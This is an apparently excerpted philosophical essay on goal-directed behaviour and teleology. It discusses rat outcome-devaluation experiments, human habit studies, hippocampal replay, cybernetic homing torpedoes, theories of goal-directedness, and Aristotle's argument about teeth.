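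Peters (2019), in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, argues that adults usually explain actions by mental states, even when they don't mention those states. It sounds odd to say that Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner, but that she didn't believe she was late. Peters infers that people who explain her call by her lateness are implicitly attributing the belief to her.

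He also cites studies by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who collected more than 6,000 explanations from over 700 people. People cited what Malle calls reasons in about 80 per cent of their explanations of their own behaviour and 60 per cent of their explanations of other people's. Malle counts these as attributing beliefs or desires. But most of the explanations did not mention a mental state, so the figures support Peters only if his argument about Jane is sound.

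That argument shows less than he claims. It would be equally odd to say that a match lit because someone struck it but there was no oxygen. The explanation requires oxygen but does not cite it. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) makes a similar distinction. If Ashwin buys Sarah lilies because she likes them, he must believe that she likes them, but it does not follow that her liking them is his reason *because* he believes it.

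Malle's other results are better evidence for Peters. People give reasons more often for their own actions than for other people's, even when they know the other person well. This difference is surprising if everyone explains all actions in the same way, by publicly available facts. But the results concern how people explain actions, and people may leave out a cause of the action.

Explaining behaviour by the facts that count in favour of it avoids backward causation, because the fact that running will get someone to her train is already true while she is running. But the climber is a difficulty for this kind of explanation too. He knew that loosening his hold would rid him of the weight, and his hand loosened. That fact counted in favour of the movement, at least from his point of view, but he did not loosen his hold for that reason.

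### What each side still owes

*Reasons and Action Explanation* argues that every theory of action, not only causal ones, must explain how an agent's reasons guide her. Causal theorists can begin to do so by appealing to sensitivity and guidance, but they must still explain how closely a movement must follow the agent's aim and whether it matters if another agent helps it do so.

Non-causal theorists need to explain why people's bodies so reliably do what their ends require. When the woman leaves early to catch her train, her nerves and muscles take her to the station. This looks like an extraordinary coincidence if her having that end makes no difference to what her nerves and muscles do. If it does make a difference, the theorists need to explain why it is not a cause.

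## A rat at a lever: testing whether an animal acts on a representation of the outcome

We can often guess what a person would have done if her aim had been different. Unlike her, a rat can't tell us what it is aiming at when it presses a lever, but experimenters can change how much it wants the food that the lever produces and see whether it presses less. This intervenes on the animal's goal, like telling the driver that the supermarket has moved.

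For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists would have expected the intervention to make no difference. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, according to which a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done in it. On this account, a rat that has earned many pellets presses the lever because it is in the box with the lever, and it need not have learned that pressing produces pellets. Psychologists call this a stimulus-response habit. Edward Tolman held instead that animals expect particular outcomes and act to get them. According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), the dispute made little progress until researchers had an experiment that could distinguish between the two accounts.

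### Making the food worthless

That experiment is called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson reported the first successful version in 1981, and *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the procedure.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. The other food arrived from time to time whatever they did.
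2. The experimenters took the lever away. They let each rat eat one of the two foods and then made it ill, until it refused to eat that food. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
3. The experimenters put the lever back and counted presses, but delivered no food of either kind.

In the short training Nelson describes, the rats earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 on a schedule that required about nine presses per pellet. In the final test, rats that had stopped liking the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had stopped liking the free food.

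Both groups had been ill, and both now refused a food they used to eat in that box, so neither general sickness nor a dislike of the box explains why one group pressed less. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food they refused. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a different comparison from the 1981 work, with rats that received the pellets and the illness at separate times. Those rats pressed more than rats that fell ill after eating the pellets, which suggests that aversion to the food reduced pressing.

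Stimulus-response theory predicts no difference in the final test. The lever was absent while the rats learned to dislike the food, so nothing could have weakened the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. A rat that presses only because of this connection should press as often as before, even though it would refuse the pellet if one appeared.

The test works only because no food appears. If pellets still arrived, even a rat acting from pure habit would soon slow down, because the disgusting pellets would punish its presses. *Stimulus control of habits* shows how misleading a test with pellets could be. When no food came, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed about as much as rats without one. When the pellets returned, the rats with the aversion pressed much less, because they had learned something new at the lever. Adams and Dickinson's test gave the rats nothing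 new to learn about the food, so the difference must have come from what they had learned before the test.

Because no food is delivered during the test, there is also no later pellet that could explain the pressing. Like the woman whose train is cancelled, the rat is working for something that never comes.

### How long training changes the result

Before 1981, several experimenters, including Adams in 1980, tried to reduce rats' lever pressing by devaluation, and all failed. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, at one press per pellet. Half of each group then learned to dislike the pellets. Nelson reports how these rats compared with the others in their group.

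| Pellets earned in training | Pressing when no food came | Pressing when food came again |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Less than the others | Less than the others |
| 500 | About the same | Less than the others |

The last column shows that the rats with long training had acquired an aversion to the pellets. The aversion did not affect how often they pressed the lever until the pellets arrived.

Adams found that repetition alone does not explain how an action becomes a habit. He gave some rats only 100 pellets for pressing but many more free pellets while the lever was out of reach. Their pressing also became insensitive to devaluation.

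The way in which pressing pays matters too. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. If B is the number of presses per minute and n is that chance, the number of pellets per minute is

Y = nB

With n at one in ten, a rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles its pellets from one a minute to two. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and presses before then earn nothing. Perez and Dickinson give a widely accepted formula for this case,

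Y = B/(tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. If t is one minute and a is 1, doubling the rate from 10 presses to 20 raises the yield only from 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95.

In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues trained rats on ratio and interval schedules and matched the chance that a press would produce food. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. Perez and Dickinson's explanation is that a rat on an interval schedule gets hardly any more food by pressing more, so it has little evidence that food depends on pressing. The failures before 1981 had all used interval schedules.

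In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) doubts that this is the whole explanation. In some procedures, rats form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on, and devaluing the food still made them press less after about 1,054 rewarded presses. About half the tones in those sessions brought no food. When every tone brought food, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

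Insensitivity to devaluation does not always come from long practice. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats pressed less for a devalued food after 16 training sessions, but not after two, eight or 31. One would expect insensitivity after 31 sessions, but rats trained for only two or eight had hardly had time to form a habit of the usual kind. Perhaps they had not yet learned what the lever did.

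### The failure to make habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported the same change in people. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three days pressing keys to earn two snacks, and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five failed attempts to produce habits in people by long training, two of them modelled on Tricomi's experiment. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of an electric shock to the wrist. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. The students with more training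 were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

Two other teams also failed to repeat Tricomi's result. But most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, whether their training had been short or long. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits within a day, which leaves little for further training to add.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think many of those participants still wanted the snack, since someone full of crisps may be glad to earn another bag for later. The researchers therefore used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The length of training again made no difference, but this time most participants responded in line with the new values. The researchers also reanalysed the data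 from the two snack studies and found more habit-like pressing where eating the snack had reduced its appeal less.

Many of the apparent habits were therefore probably ordinary actions with a goal that the experimenters wrongly thought they had removed. This is less of a worry for Adams's rats, because they pressed the lever less as soon as the food returned.

People surely do have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people responded out of habit when they had to answer very quickly and according to their current goals when they had more time. The training may also have been too short. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition did not make people less sensitive to changes in value, but they reported that their responses felt more automatic. The study suggests that a measurable change might take weeks or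 months of repetition.

### Wanting the food and knowing how to get it

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action intentional, meaning that the animal performs it for a goal. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on how much the animal currently values the outcome, and the belief criterion requires it to depend on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome. These are close to the pro attitude and the belief in Davidson's account of the driver, but an experimenter can test for each in an animal that cannot speak.

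Devaluation tests the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, experimenters change whether the action produces the food while keeping the food equally attractive. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual method, in which an animal that has learned to press for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. Animals then press less, but this alone is weak evidence of a belief, since they may be busy eating the free food.

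In a stricter test, pressing a lever prevents a reward. In 1998 Dickinson and his colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then also delivered a sugar solution about every 30 seconds. Both levers still produced pellets, but pressing one of them delayed the sugar. Nelson reports that rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever came to press that one less. Rats that had earned 360 did not distinguish between the levers. Being less hungry or busy drinking would not have given a rat a reason to prefer one lever to the other, so the first group must have learned what each lever did.

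Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this second kind of test was no better than devaluation at revealing habits in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

In a later reply to critics, Heyes and Dickinson said that their criteria were useful in practice but not logically conclusive. Nobody can test whether an animal has a particular belief without assuming other things about the animal. A rat that keeps pressing after devaluation may not know that pressing produces pellets, or it may know this and still like them. The same problem arises with the people who kept pressing for snacks.

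### Damaging the part of the brain that controls the habit

If the rat's present state determines whether it presses for a goal or out of habit, we should be able to switch it between the two by changing its brain. Nelson describes several experiments that did this. In one, rats had enough training to form a habit and then learned to dislike the sugar they had been earning. Rats with intact brains pressed as much as before. Those with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, pressed less, as rats do after short training. Damage to the inner part instead made rats insensitive both to devaluation and to whether pressing produced food.

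In these experiments the damage usually came before training, so it may have changed what the rats learned. Coutureau and Killcross avoided this problem in a 2003 study by training rats until pressing was a habit and only then temporarily switching off the infralimbic cortex, a small region near the front of the brain. Devaluation then affected the rats' pressing again. The rats had therefore not forgotten what the lever produced, although this knowledge had stopped influencing what they did.

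This is a problem for anyone who explains the pressing entirely by past rewards, because the rats had the same history of rewards whether or not the region was working. Past rewards explain how the rats acquired both a habit and knowledge of what the lever does, but the rats' present state determines which of these controls the pressing.

### A path in the brain before the journey

In a lever test, researchers can infer what a rat has learned only from how often it presses. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, seem to show a goal representation more directly. Many cells there are "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Researchers can identify the path by comparing the sequence with the cells' activity during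 real journeys.

In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded such sequences in rats that alternated between searching an open arena for food in unpredictable places and returning to a place that reliably had it. That place changed every day, and for most of a session the rats had to reach it from starting points they had not used before. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* reports that when a rat was away from the food site, its sequences tended strongly to trace a path from its location to the site.

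Usually the rat could not simply have been replaying an earlier journey, because it had never made that one before. The sequence occurred before the rat set off, so it is the kind of present state that the causal account requires. It also corresponds to a route to the goal in far more detail than anything the lever experiments reveal.

Later recordings support the same conclusion. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that animals sat still at the start of each journey, and that sequences of neural activity in the last three seconds before they left differed depending on where they were about to go.

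None of this shows that the sequence makes the rat go to the goal. The rat's memory of the food site might separately produce both the sequence and the journey. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, which models the 2013 task on a computer, also notes that a rat typically produced several sequences in different directions before it set off. This suggests that the sequences steer the rat less directly than the model assumes. They could still help the rat compare routes, but then something else would have to choose between the routes.

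Place cell sequences that reach ahead of the animal also do not guarantee that it will go to the right place. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, rats learned the location of a reward over a series of trials. As they gained experience, the sequences reached further ahead on both correct and incorrect trials.

Disrupting the hippocampus is a better test of causation. Many experiments using damage, drugs and genetic changes have shown that the hippocampus matters for navigation. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a goal without a working hippocampus if the goal stays in the same place. So the sequences can't be necessary for every new journey to a remembered place. They might still be necessary in Pfeiffer and Foster's task, where the rats had to learn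 a new goal each day.

Switching off the whole region is also crude, because it removes everything else the hippocampus does. Changing only the path that a sequence traces would be more informative. If the rat then set off for the wrong place, the evidence would be as good as it is for the driver's belief about the shop.

### Could the rat manage with a learned value?

Someone could accept the lever results and still deny that the rat represents food. Perhaps the rat has learned only how good pressing is, and this value, rather than any thought of pellets, makes it press.

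The simplest form of this proposal fails for the same reason as the stimulus-response theory. The value stored for pressing the lever would reflect how well pressing had gone in the past. The rat became ill while the lever was out of reach, so that value should have stayed as high as before.

A better version attaches the value to the food. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then had one injection that made them ill. In the next test, which gave no sugar, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again after the illness. If they had learned that sugar causes illness and could reason from this, they should not have needed another taste. It seems that they first had to find out that the sugar was now unpleasant, and so learn a new value for it.

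Robert Rescorla obtained a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one illness, they worked less for the food they had eaten before it, even though they had not tasted that food again. To explain the difference, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half were given an injection that made them ill immediately afterwards, and half were given it six hours later, too late for them to link the illness with the sugar. When the rats had the chain and lever again without sugar, those injected immediately performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less often.

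Balleine and colleagues infer that an action close to the food can weaken because the cues around it have become less attractive, whereas an earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned from tasting the food. A simpler reaction to cues might therefore explain part of the fall in pressing that Adams and Dickinson found. Cues in the box are unlikely to explain all of it, given the comparison with the group that had come to dislike the free food.

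So learned values seem to control much of what these rats do. But a drop in the value of sugar can slow the pressing only if something in the rat connects pressing with sugar and not with grain. This connection might be very simple. Even if the rat didn't picture a pellet or remember how it tastes, it would be enough for pressing to be linked to a brain state that eating sugar also produces, and for the rat's latest experience of sugar to have changed the value of that state.

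Whether this state counts as a representation of the food depends on how strict our standard is. It exists before the rat presses, it stands for one food rather than another, and it can mislead the rat, as when a rat that still likes the pellets presses and gets none. By that standard, briefly trained rats have a goal representation, and changing the value of the food changes what they do. A sceptic might reasonably ask for more, such as the ability to use the same representation to find food from a new starting point. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats could do that, but nobody has yet shown that the paths in their recordings guided them to the food.

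## A homing torpedo: goal-directed machines and feedback

Engineers know what steers a homing torpedo because they designed the mechanism. The torpedo picks up the sound of a ship's engines and turns towards it, and if the ship changes course, so does the torpedo. It has no desires, and it turns before any collision has happened, yet people naturally say that it is trying to hit the ship.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used machines of this kind to argue that scientists had been wrong to give up the idea of purpose. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

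A gun with such a predictor aims at a place the aircraft has not reached yet. But the predictor calculates that place from tracking data it already has, so if the pilot swerves after the gun fires, the shell will miss.

### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed towards a "final condition", in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with another object or event. Hitting a ship is one such condition. A clock's performance is not purposeful, even though the clock is useful to its owner, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. They describe a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as "intrinsically purposeful".

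"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In feedback, some of a machine's output returns to it as input. The feedback is positive if it adds to the output, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. It is negative if it opposes the output, as when the warmth from a heater makes a thermostat switch the heater off. In a machine with negative feedback, the difference between its present state and the goal controls what it does next.

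Some purposeful behaviour is too fast for feedback to correct. A frog needs to see a fly before it strikes, but it has no time to adjust the strike once it has begun. Other behaviour combines feedback with prediction, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse is heading.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had fallen into discredit mainly because people took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. They proposed to keep purpose without the later cause. They said that purposefulness, as they defined it, was "quite independent of causality". This seems to understate their case, because if the present error controls the torpedo's rudder, the error is a cause of the torpedo's turning.

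### Steering by the present error

Suppose a ship lies 20 degrees to the right of the direction in which a torpedo is heading. At regular intervals the torpedo measures this angle, which is its error, and turns through half of it. The error is therefore 20 degrees, then 10, then 5, then 2.5. (For simplicity, we can ignore the way the angle changes as the torpedo moves forward.)

Suppose the ship moves 12 degrees further to the right just after the second correction. The error is then 5 + 12 = 17 degrees, and the torpedo again turns through half of it.

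| Correction | Error if the ship stays | Turn | Error if the ship moves | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20° | 10° | 20° | 10° |
| Second | 10° | 5° | 10° | 5° |
| Third | 5° | 2.5° | 17° | 8.5° |
| Fourth | 2.5° | 1.25° | 8.5° | 4.25° |

The torpedo's first two turns are the same whether or not the ship later moves, although the move changes where the torpedo hits it. So the place of the collision doesn't affect those turns. The third turn is different because the error just before it is different.

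Suppose instead that the ship stays where it was but stops its engines after the second correction, and a decoy 12 degrees further to the right starts making the same sound. The errors are again 17 and 8.5 degrees, and the torpedo makes the same turns as when the ship moved, but this time it will never hit the ship. The torpedo turns towards the place its signal indicates, just as the driver turned towards where she believed the supermarket was.

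The torpedo doesn't have to turn through exactly half the error. If it turns through k times the error, the next error is (1 − k) times the last one. If k is 2.2, the torpedo overshoots each time, and the error goes from 20 degrees on one side to 24 on the other, then to 28.8 and 34.6. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that swings wider and wider like this until it misses its target. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings further and further as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. He is still trying to drink, so we can't identify his goal just from where his movements lead.

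### Searching for something that does not exist

Rosenblueth and colleagues use the word "goal" in two ways. They define a goal as a final condition, which for the torpedo is the collision with the ship, but they also say that a machine needs "signals from the goal". These signals must come from the ship, because a collision that has not happened cannot send any. The ship is not the final condition, but it already exists, so calling it the goal makes it sound as if a goal could guide the torpedo without backward causation.

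The American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined these definitions closely and noted, for instance, that under them a motionless object would count as behaving if other objects moved past it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained in reply that Taylor "emphatically object[ed]" to almost everything in their essay.

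His most important objection, which Israel Scheffler developed in 1959, concerned missing goals. If a goal is an object that sends signals, a search for something that does not exist has no goal. In *Teleology*, Tugby gives the example of scientists who search for an element they have no hope of finding. They are looking for something, but nothing out there is guiding them to it.

One could answer that the goal is the end the behaviour would reach if all went well, rather than an object. Scheffler's other objection is that too many ends then qualify as goals. Whatever route a torpedo takes to the ship, it also destroys itself and makes a loud noise when it gets there.

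The difficulty is worse when the behaviour fails to achieve its goal. Tugby imagines that his baby son cried in the night while the baby's parents were too deeply asleep to respond. The baby might have been crying for milk, for company or for a cuddle, and nothing that happened afterwards determines which. If having a goal depends only on how something behaves, there may be no fact about what the baby wanted.

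We might settle this by asking what the baby would have done in other circumstances. Scheffler's example was a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. Perhaps getting out is its goal because it would leave if the door opened. But as Tugby explains, following the philosopher Lowell Nissen, the dog might feel the bitter cold outside and decide to stay. We could add that it would leave unless its goal changed, but then we would be using the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is.

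This circularity is less of a problem for the torpedo. An engineer can work out how it would turn in response to any sound, and can explain this by its wiring without mentioning goals. But it is still unclear how to describe the torpedo's goal, because it might be steering towards the ship or towards the sound, and the two are ordinarily in the same place.

Experiments can separate a goal from the things that normally accompany it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant. The benefit may be something that normally goes with the right brightness, such as oxygen (Wright's suggestion) or safety from predators (which Okasha thinks more likely). The decoy is a similar experiment on the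 torpedo. The torpedo follows the sound even when there is no ship, and it does not follow a silent ship, which gives us reason to say that its behaviour is directed at the sound.

Tugby thinks it still seems correct to say that a missile that follows a decoy had the goal of destroying its target. The people who launched it did have that goal. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could not infer the missile's own goal from theirs, because they held that a machine's goal may differ from what its designers intended. For example, a weapon might reliably pursue the wrong victims. On their view, a torpedo that reaches a decoy may have achieved its own goal, even though it did not do what the navy wanted.

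### A marble in a bowl

Other philosophers tried to define goal-directedness in people, animals and machines by how the system is organised. Richard Braithwaite emphasised that a goal-directed system can reach the same end by many routes and in many conditions. Gerd Sommerhoff defined a formal correlation between what a system does and the circumstances it has to deal with. For example, if the ship had been somewhere else, the torpedo would have made a different turn, suited to that position.

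Ernest Nagel gave the most detailed account. A system is directed towards a state G if, when a change in one of its parts would by itself take the system out of G, other parts change to compensate. One of his examples is the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90 per cent water. If an animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove water from the blood faster. If it sweats, they remove less, and its muscles release more water into the blood. None of these accounts requires a later event to cause an earlier one, because the system is already organised to compensate before any disturbance occurs.

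A marble in a bowl is a problem for these accounts because it seems to qualify as goal-directed, yet few people think it is trying to get to the bottom. It settles there wherever on the rim we release it, so it satisfies Braithwaite. If we push it to the left it rolls back to the right, and a harder push brings a stronger force in return, which looks like Sommerhoff's correlation. It also returns to the same state after we disturb it, as Nagel requires.

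Nagel therefore added a condition from Sommerhoff, that the variables controlling the system must be independent, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of another. He illustrates this with the governor of a steam engine, whose weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. If the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms. The marble fails this test because, by the laws of motion, its position in the bowl determines the force that pushes it back. The torpedo passes because, without the connecting wires, its rudder could be at any angle whatever the direction of the sound.

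Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that no version of this condition works. If we require only that two independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since temperature changes the length of the band and gravity acts on the weight. If we require two independent forces that restore the system, the pendulum still qualifies once we give it a steel weight and put a magnet underneath. If we also require the forces to work in coordination, we exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the amount of water in the blood.

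Making a system more complicated doesn't make it goal-directed either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

In his last version of the condition, Nagel required the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, to match the restoring force to the disturbance. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl satisfies this too. If we shatter the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back, so its return depends on how the system is put together.

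The shattered bowl is a weaker example than the pendulums. A governor's arms and its engine survive being disconnected, and we could reconnect them the wrong way round, so that the engine got more steam the faster it ran. If we crossed two wires in the torpedo, it would turn away from ships. The bowl has no separate part that responds to the marble's position and could be reconnected to produce a different force.

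The marble also differs from the torpedo in where its energy comes from. It rolls back with energy from the push, so Rosenblueth and colleagues would class its behaviour as passive. The sound of a ship only affects a device that controls the torpedo's rudder, and the torpedo's own motor supplies the energy for the turn. That is why a decoy can misdirect the torpedo. A magnet could hold the marble against the side of the bowl, but only by pulling it there, not by giving it a false indication of where the bottom is.

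Tugby wonders why we should not say that the marble is slightly goal-directed. Braithwaite and Nagel both allowed for degrees, and Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been willing to include even a magnetic compass. Nagel also doubted whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes his remark that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Putting the marble at the lowest end of such a scale seems harmless, as long as we do not conclude that something in the marble stands for the bottom of the bowl.

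Bedau thinks that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour does nobody any good. If an organ like a marble in a bowl helped an animal keep its balance, the marble's rolling would serve the animal's goals. That benefit may explain what the rolling is for, but the marble would roll in the same way without the animal. Likewise, a torpedo launched by accident after a war had ended would benefit nobody, but it would steer just as well.

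### An inner state or a surrounding field

In a 1976 book, Andrew Woodfield divided theories of goal-directed behaviour into two types. Externalist theories identify and explain such behaviour by its outward form alone. Internalist theories hold that we must also refer to something inside the thing that is behaving. The examples of the decoy and the crossed wires support internalism, because the torpedo's response to a sound depends on how its parts are connected.

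Okasha reports that Woodfield, an internalist, held that our basic idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to processes produced by an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, although nothing in the tadpole's genes is much like a desire. Okasha agrees with Nagel about tadpoles, but adds that people may still be modelling such goals on human ones.

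The biologist Ernst Mayr held instead that an internal program guides a goal-directed process and encodes its goal. Since the program exists before the process starts, there is no backward causation. Mayr thought that negative feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel objected mainly that we can tell which processes have goals even though we usually cannot observe the program. Okasha answers that how we recognise a goal-directed process need not be what makes it goal-directed. This also defends Woodfield, since people could recognise a torpedo as goal-directed by its movements even if an inner state made it so.

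In *Recent Research*, a summary of his work, the American biologist Daniel McShea instead says that anything goal-directed is guided by a larger "field" that surrounds it. For a homing torpedo, this is the field of sound that spreads out from the target ship. Babcock and McShea argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that mechanisms alone cannot explain such behaviour.

The proposal avoids backward causation, because the sound already surrounds the torpedo when it turns. Unlike a description of the wiring, it also explains why the torpedo can still steer toward its target after a wave knocks it off course. There is sound to steer by wherever the torpedo ends up.

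McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that goal-directed things are partly free to wander and partly directed by the field, and that the two are in a delicate balance. This might place the marble low on the scale, since the shape of the bowl leaves it little freedom.

But the field does not determine the torpedo's goal by itself. A drifting log in the same field of sound would not turn towards the ship, and a torpedo with crossed wires would turn away from it. Field theorists accept that inner machinery is necessary. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), for example, says that a beetle could not move away from a dung pile without its visual system and nerves. If the same field can direct one torpedo towards a ship and another away from it, the difference between their goals must lie inside them.

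The theory also has trouble with cases where the goal is missing. In a silent sea there is no field of sound, but a torpedo circling there would turn towards a ship as soon as one started its engines. A theory that places all the guidance in the field does not explain what the torpedo is ready to follow.

### What could be the torpedo's goal

The error signal is one candidate for a present goal inside the torpedo, because it exists before each turn and causes that turn. But when the torpedo points straight at the sound, the error is zero, and it would be strange to say that the torpedo has then lost its goal.

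A better candidate is the value the machine compares with what it detects. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, shows the usual arrangement, in which a "comparator" computes the difference between a reference signal and the signal from the sensors. In a thermostat, the dial sets the reference. According to Tugby, the philosopher Frederick Adams thought the dial could represent the thermostat's goal. If someone sets it to 20 degrees, that is the temperature the thermostat is directed towards, even if the heater breaks and the room stays cold.

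The torpedo's reference value is an angle of zero, with the sound straight ahead. Suppose an engineer changes it to 5 degrees, so that the torpedo turns through half the difference between the measured angle and 5. If the ship again starts 20 degrees to the right, the angle goes from 20 to 12.5, then to 8.75 and 6.875, and approaches 5. The torpedo will keep pointing to the left of the ship. The ship and its sound are the same as before, so the setting is a cause of how the torpedo turns, by the same test that showed the driver's belief was a cause of her turn.

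The torpedo's setting exists before the launch, whether or not there is a ship. Defining the goal by this setting therefore avoids the objection from backward causation and allows a torpedo in an empty sea to have a goal. It also limits which ends count as goals. The torpedo corrects its course by the angle of the sound, not by the state of the cook's saucepans, so destroying the saucepans is not its goal.

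Tugby objects to calling such a setting a representation. He thinks that representing something may require a state that is about it in the way thoughts are, and that a thermostat has such states only metaphorically. He prefers to say that some physical things have powers directed at ends, and that we cannot explain this directedness in other terms. This seems unnecessary for the torpedo, because its wiring already explains why it turns towards sounds. Saying that it also has a power directed at doing so does not help us predict or explain any turn that the wiring doesn't.

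Tugby's objection has more force against the simplest torpedoes. Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side, and its rudder turns it towards whichever one receives the louder sound. It will settle with the sound straight ahead, but no part of it stores zero as a target. Its present organisation keeps it on course, but it has nothing we could pick out as a representation of a goal. If a torpedo instead has an adjustable setting for where the sound should be, that setting is a separate state, which we can reasonably call a present goal.

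This state specifies only the direction of a sound, not a collision or a sunken ship. It is also less like a desire than the state the briefly trained rats were in, because they pressed the lever less when they no longer wanted the food. The torpedo would keep turning towards the sound even if it came from the ship that had launched it.

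## Teeth that suit their work: functions without any representation of an end

A torpedo with an adjustable setting contains something we can reasonably call a goal, but a growing tooth does not. A child's first permanent molars start to form years before she bites anything with them, and nothing in her jaw checks their shape against the food she will eat. Yet it seems true that her front teeth are sharp in order to cut food and her back teeth broad in order to grind it. "In order to" can't refer to her desires here, since she never wanted her teeth to be any particular shape.

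### Aristotle's reply to a man who thinks teeth are like rain

In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle imagines an opponent who denies that teeth have a purpose and compares them to rain. Vapour rises, cools, turns into water and has to come down, and as a result the corn grows. But rain also spoils corn on the threshing floor, and nobody thinks it falls in order to do that. Perhaps front teeth likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity, and are useful only by coincidence. On this view, animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, while the others died out, as the early Greek philosopher Empedocles said of his "man-faced ox-progeny".

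Aristotle's reply has six steps.

1. Teeth, like other natural things, always or nearly always come about in the same way.
2. Coincidences do not. We call frequent rain a coincidence in summer, for example, but not in winter.
3. So it is not a coincidence that teeth come up as they do.
4. Such things happen either by coincidence or for an end.
5. So teeth come up as they do for an end.
6. Teeth exist by nature, as the opponent agrees, so some natural things are for an end.

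Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, explains why this seems to beg the question. If Aristotle means that animals have always come about in this regular way, the opponent will disagree, because he thinks well-formed animals were once rare. If Aristotle means only that they do so now, the opponent will agree but say that what is now regular began as a coincidence. John Cooper thinks the argument relies on Aristotle's belief that species are eternal.

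Step 4 is also doubtful, since Aristotle thought the liver produces bile as a necessary by-product, neither by coincidence nor for an end. Scharle answers that step 4 covers only things that already appear to have a purpose, as teeth do. But even if teeth have a purpose, we can't tell from their regularity which of their effects it is. A heart makes a sound as regularly as it moves blood, and nobody thinks we have hearts for the sake of the sound.

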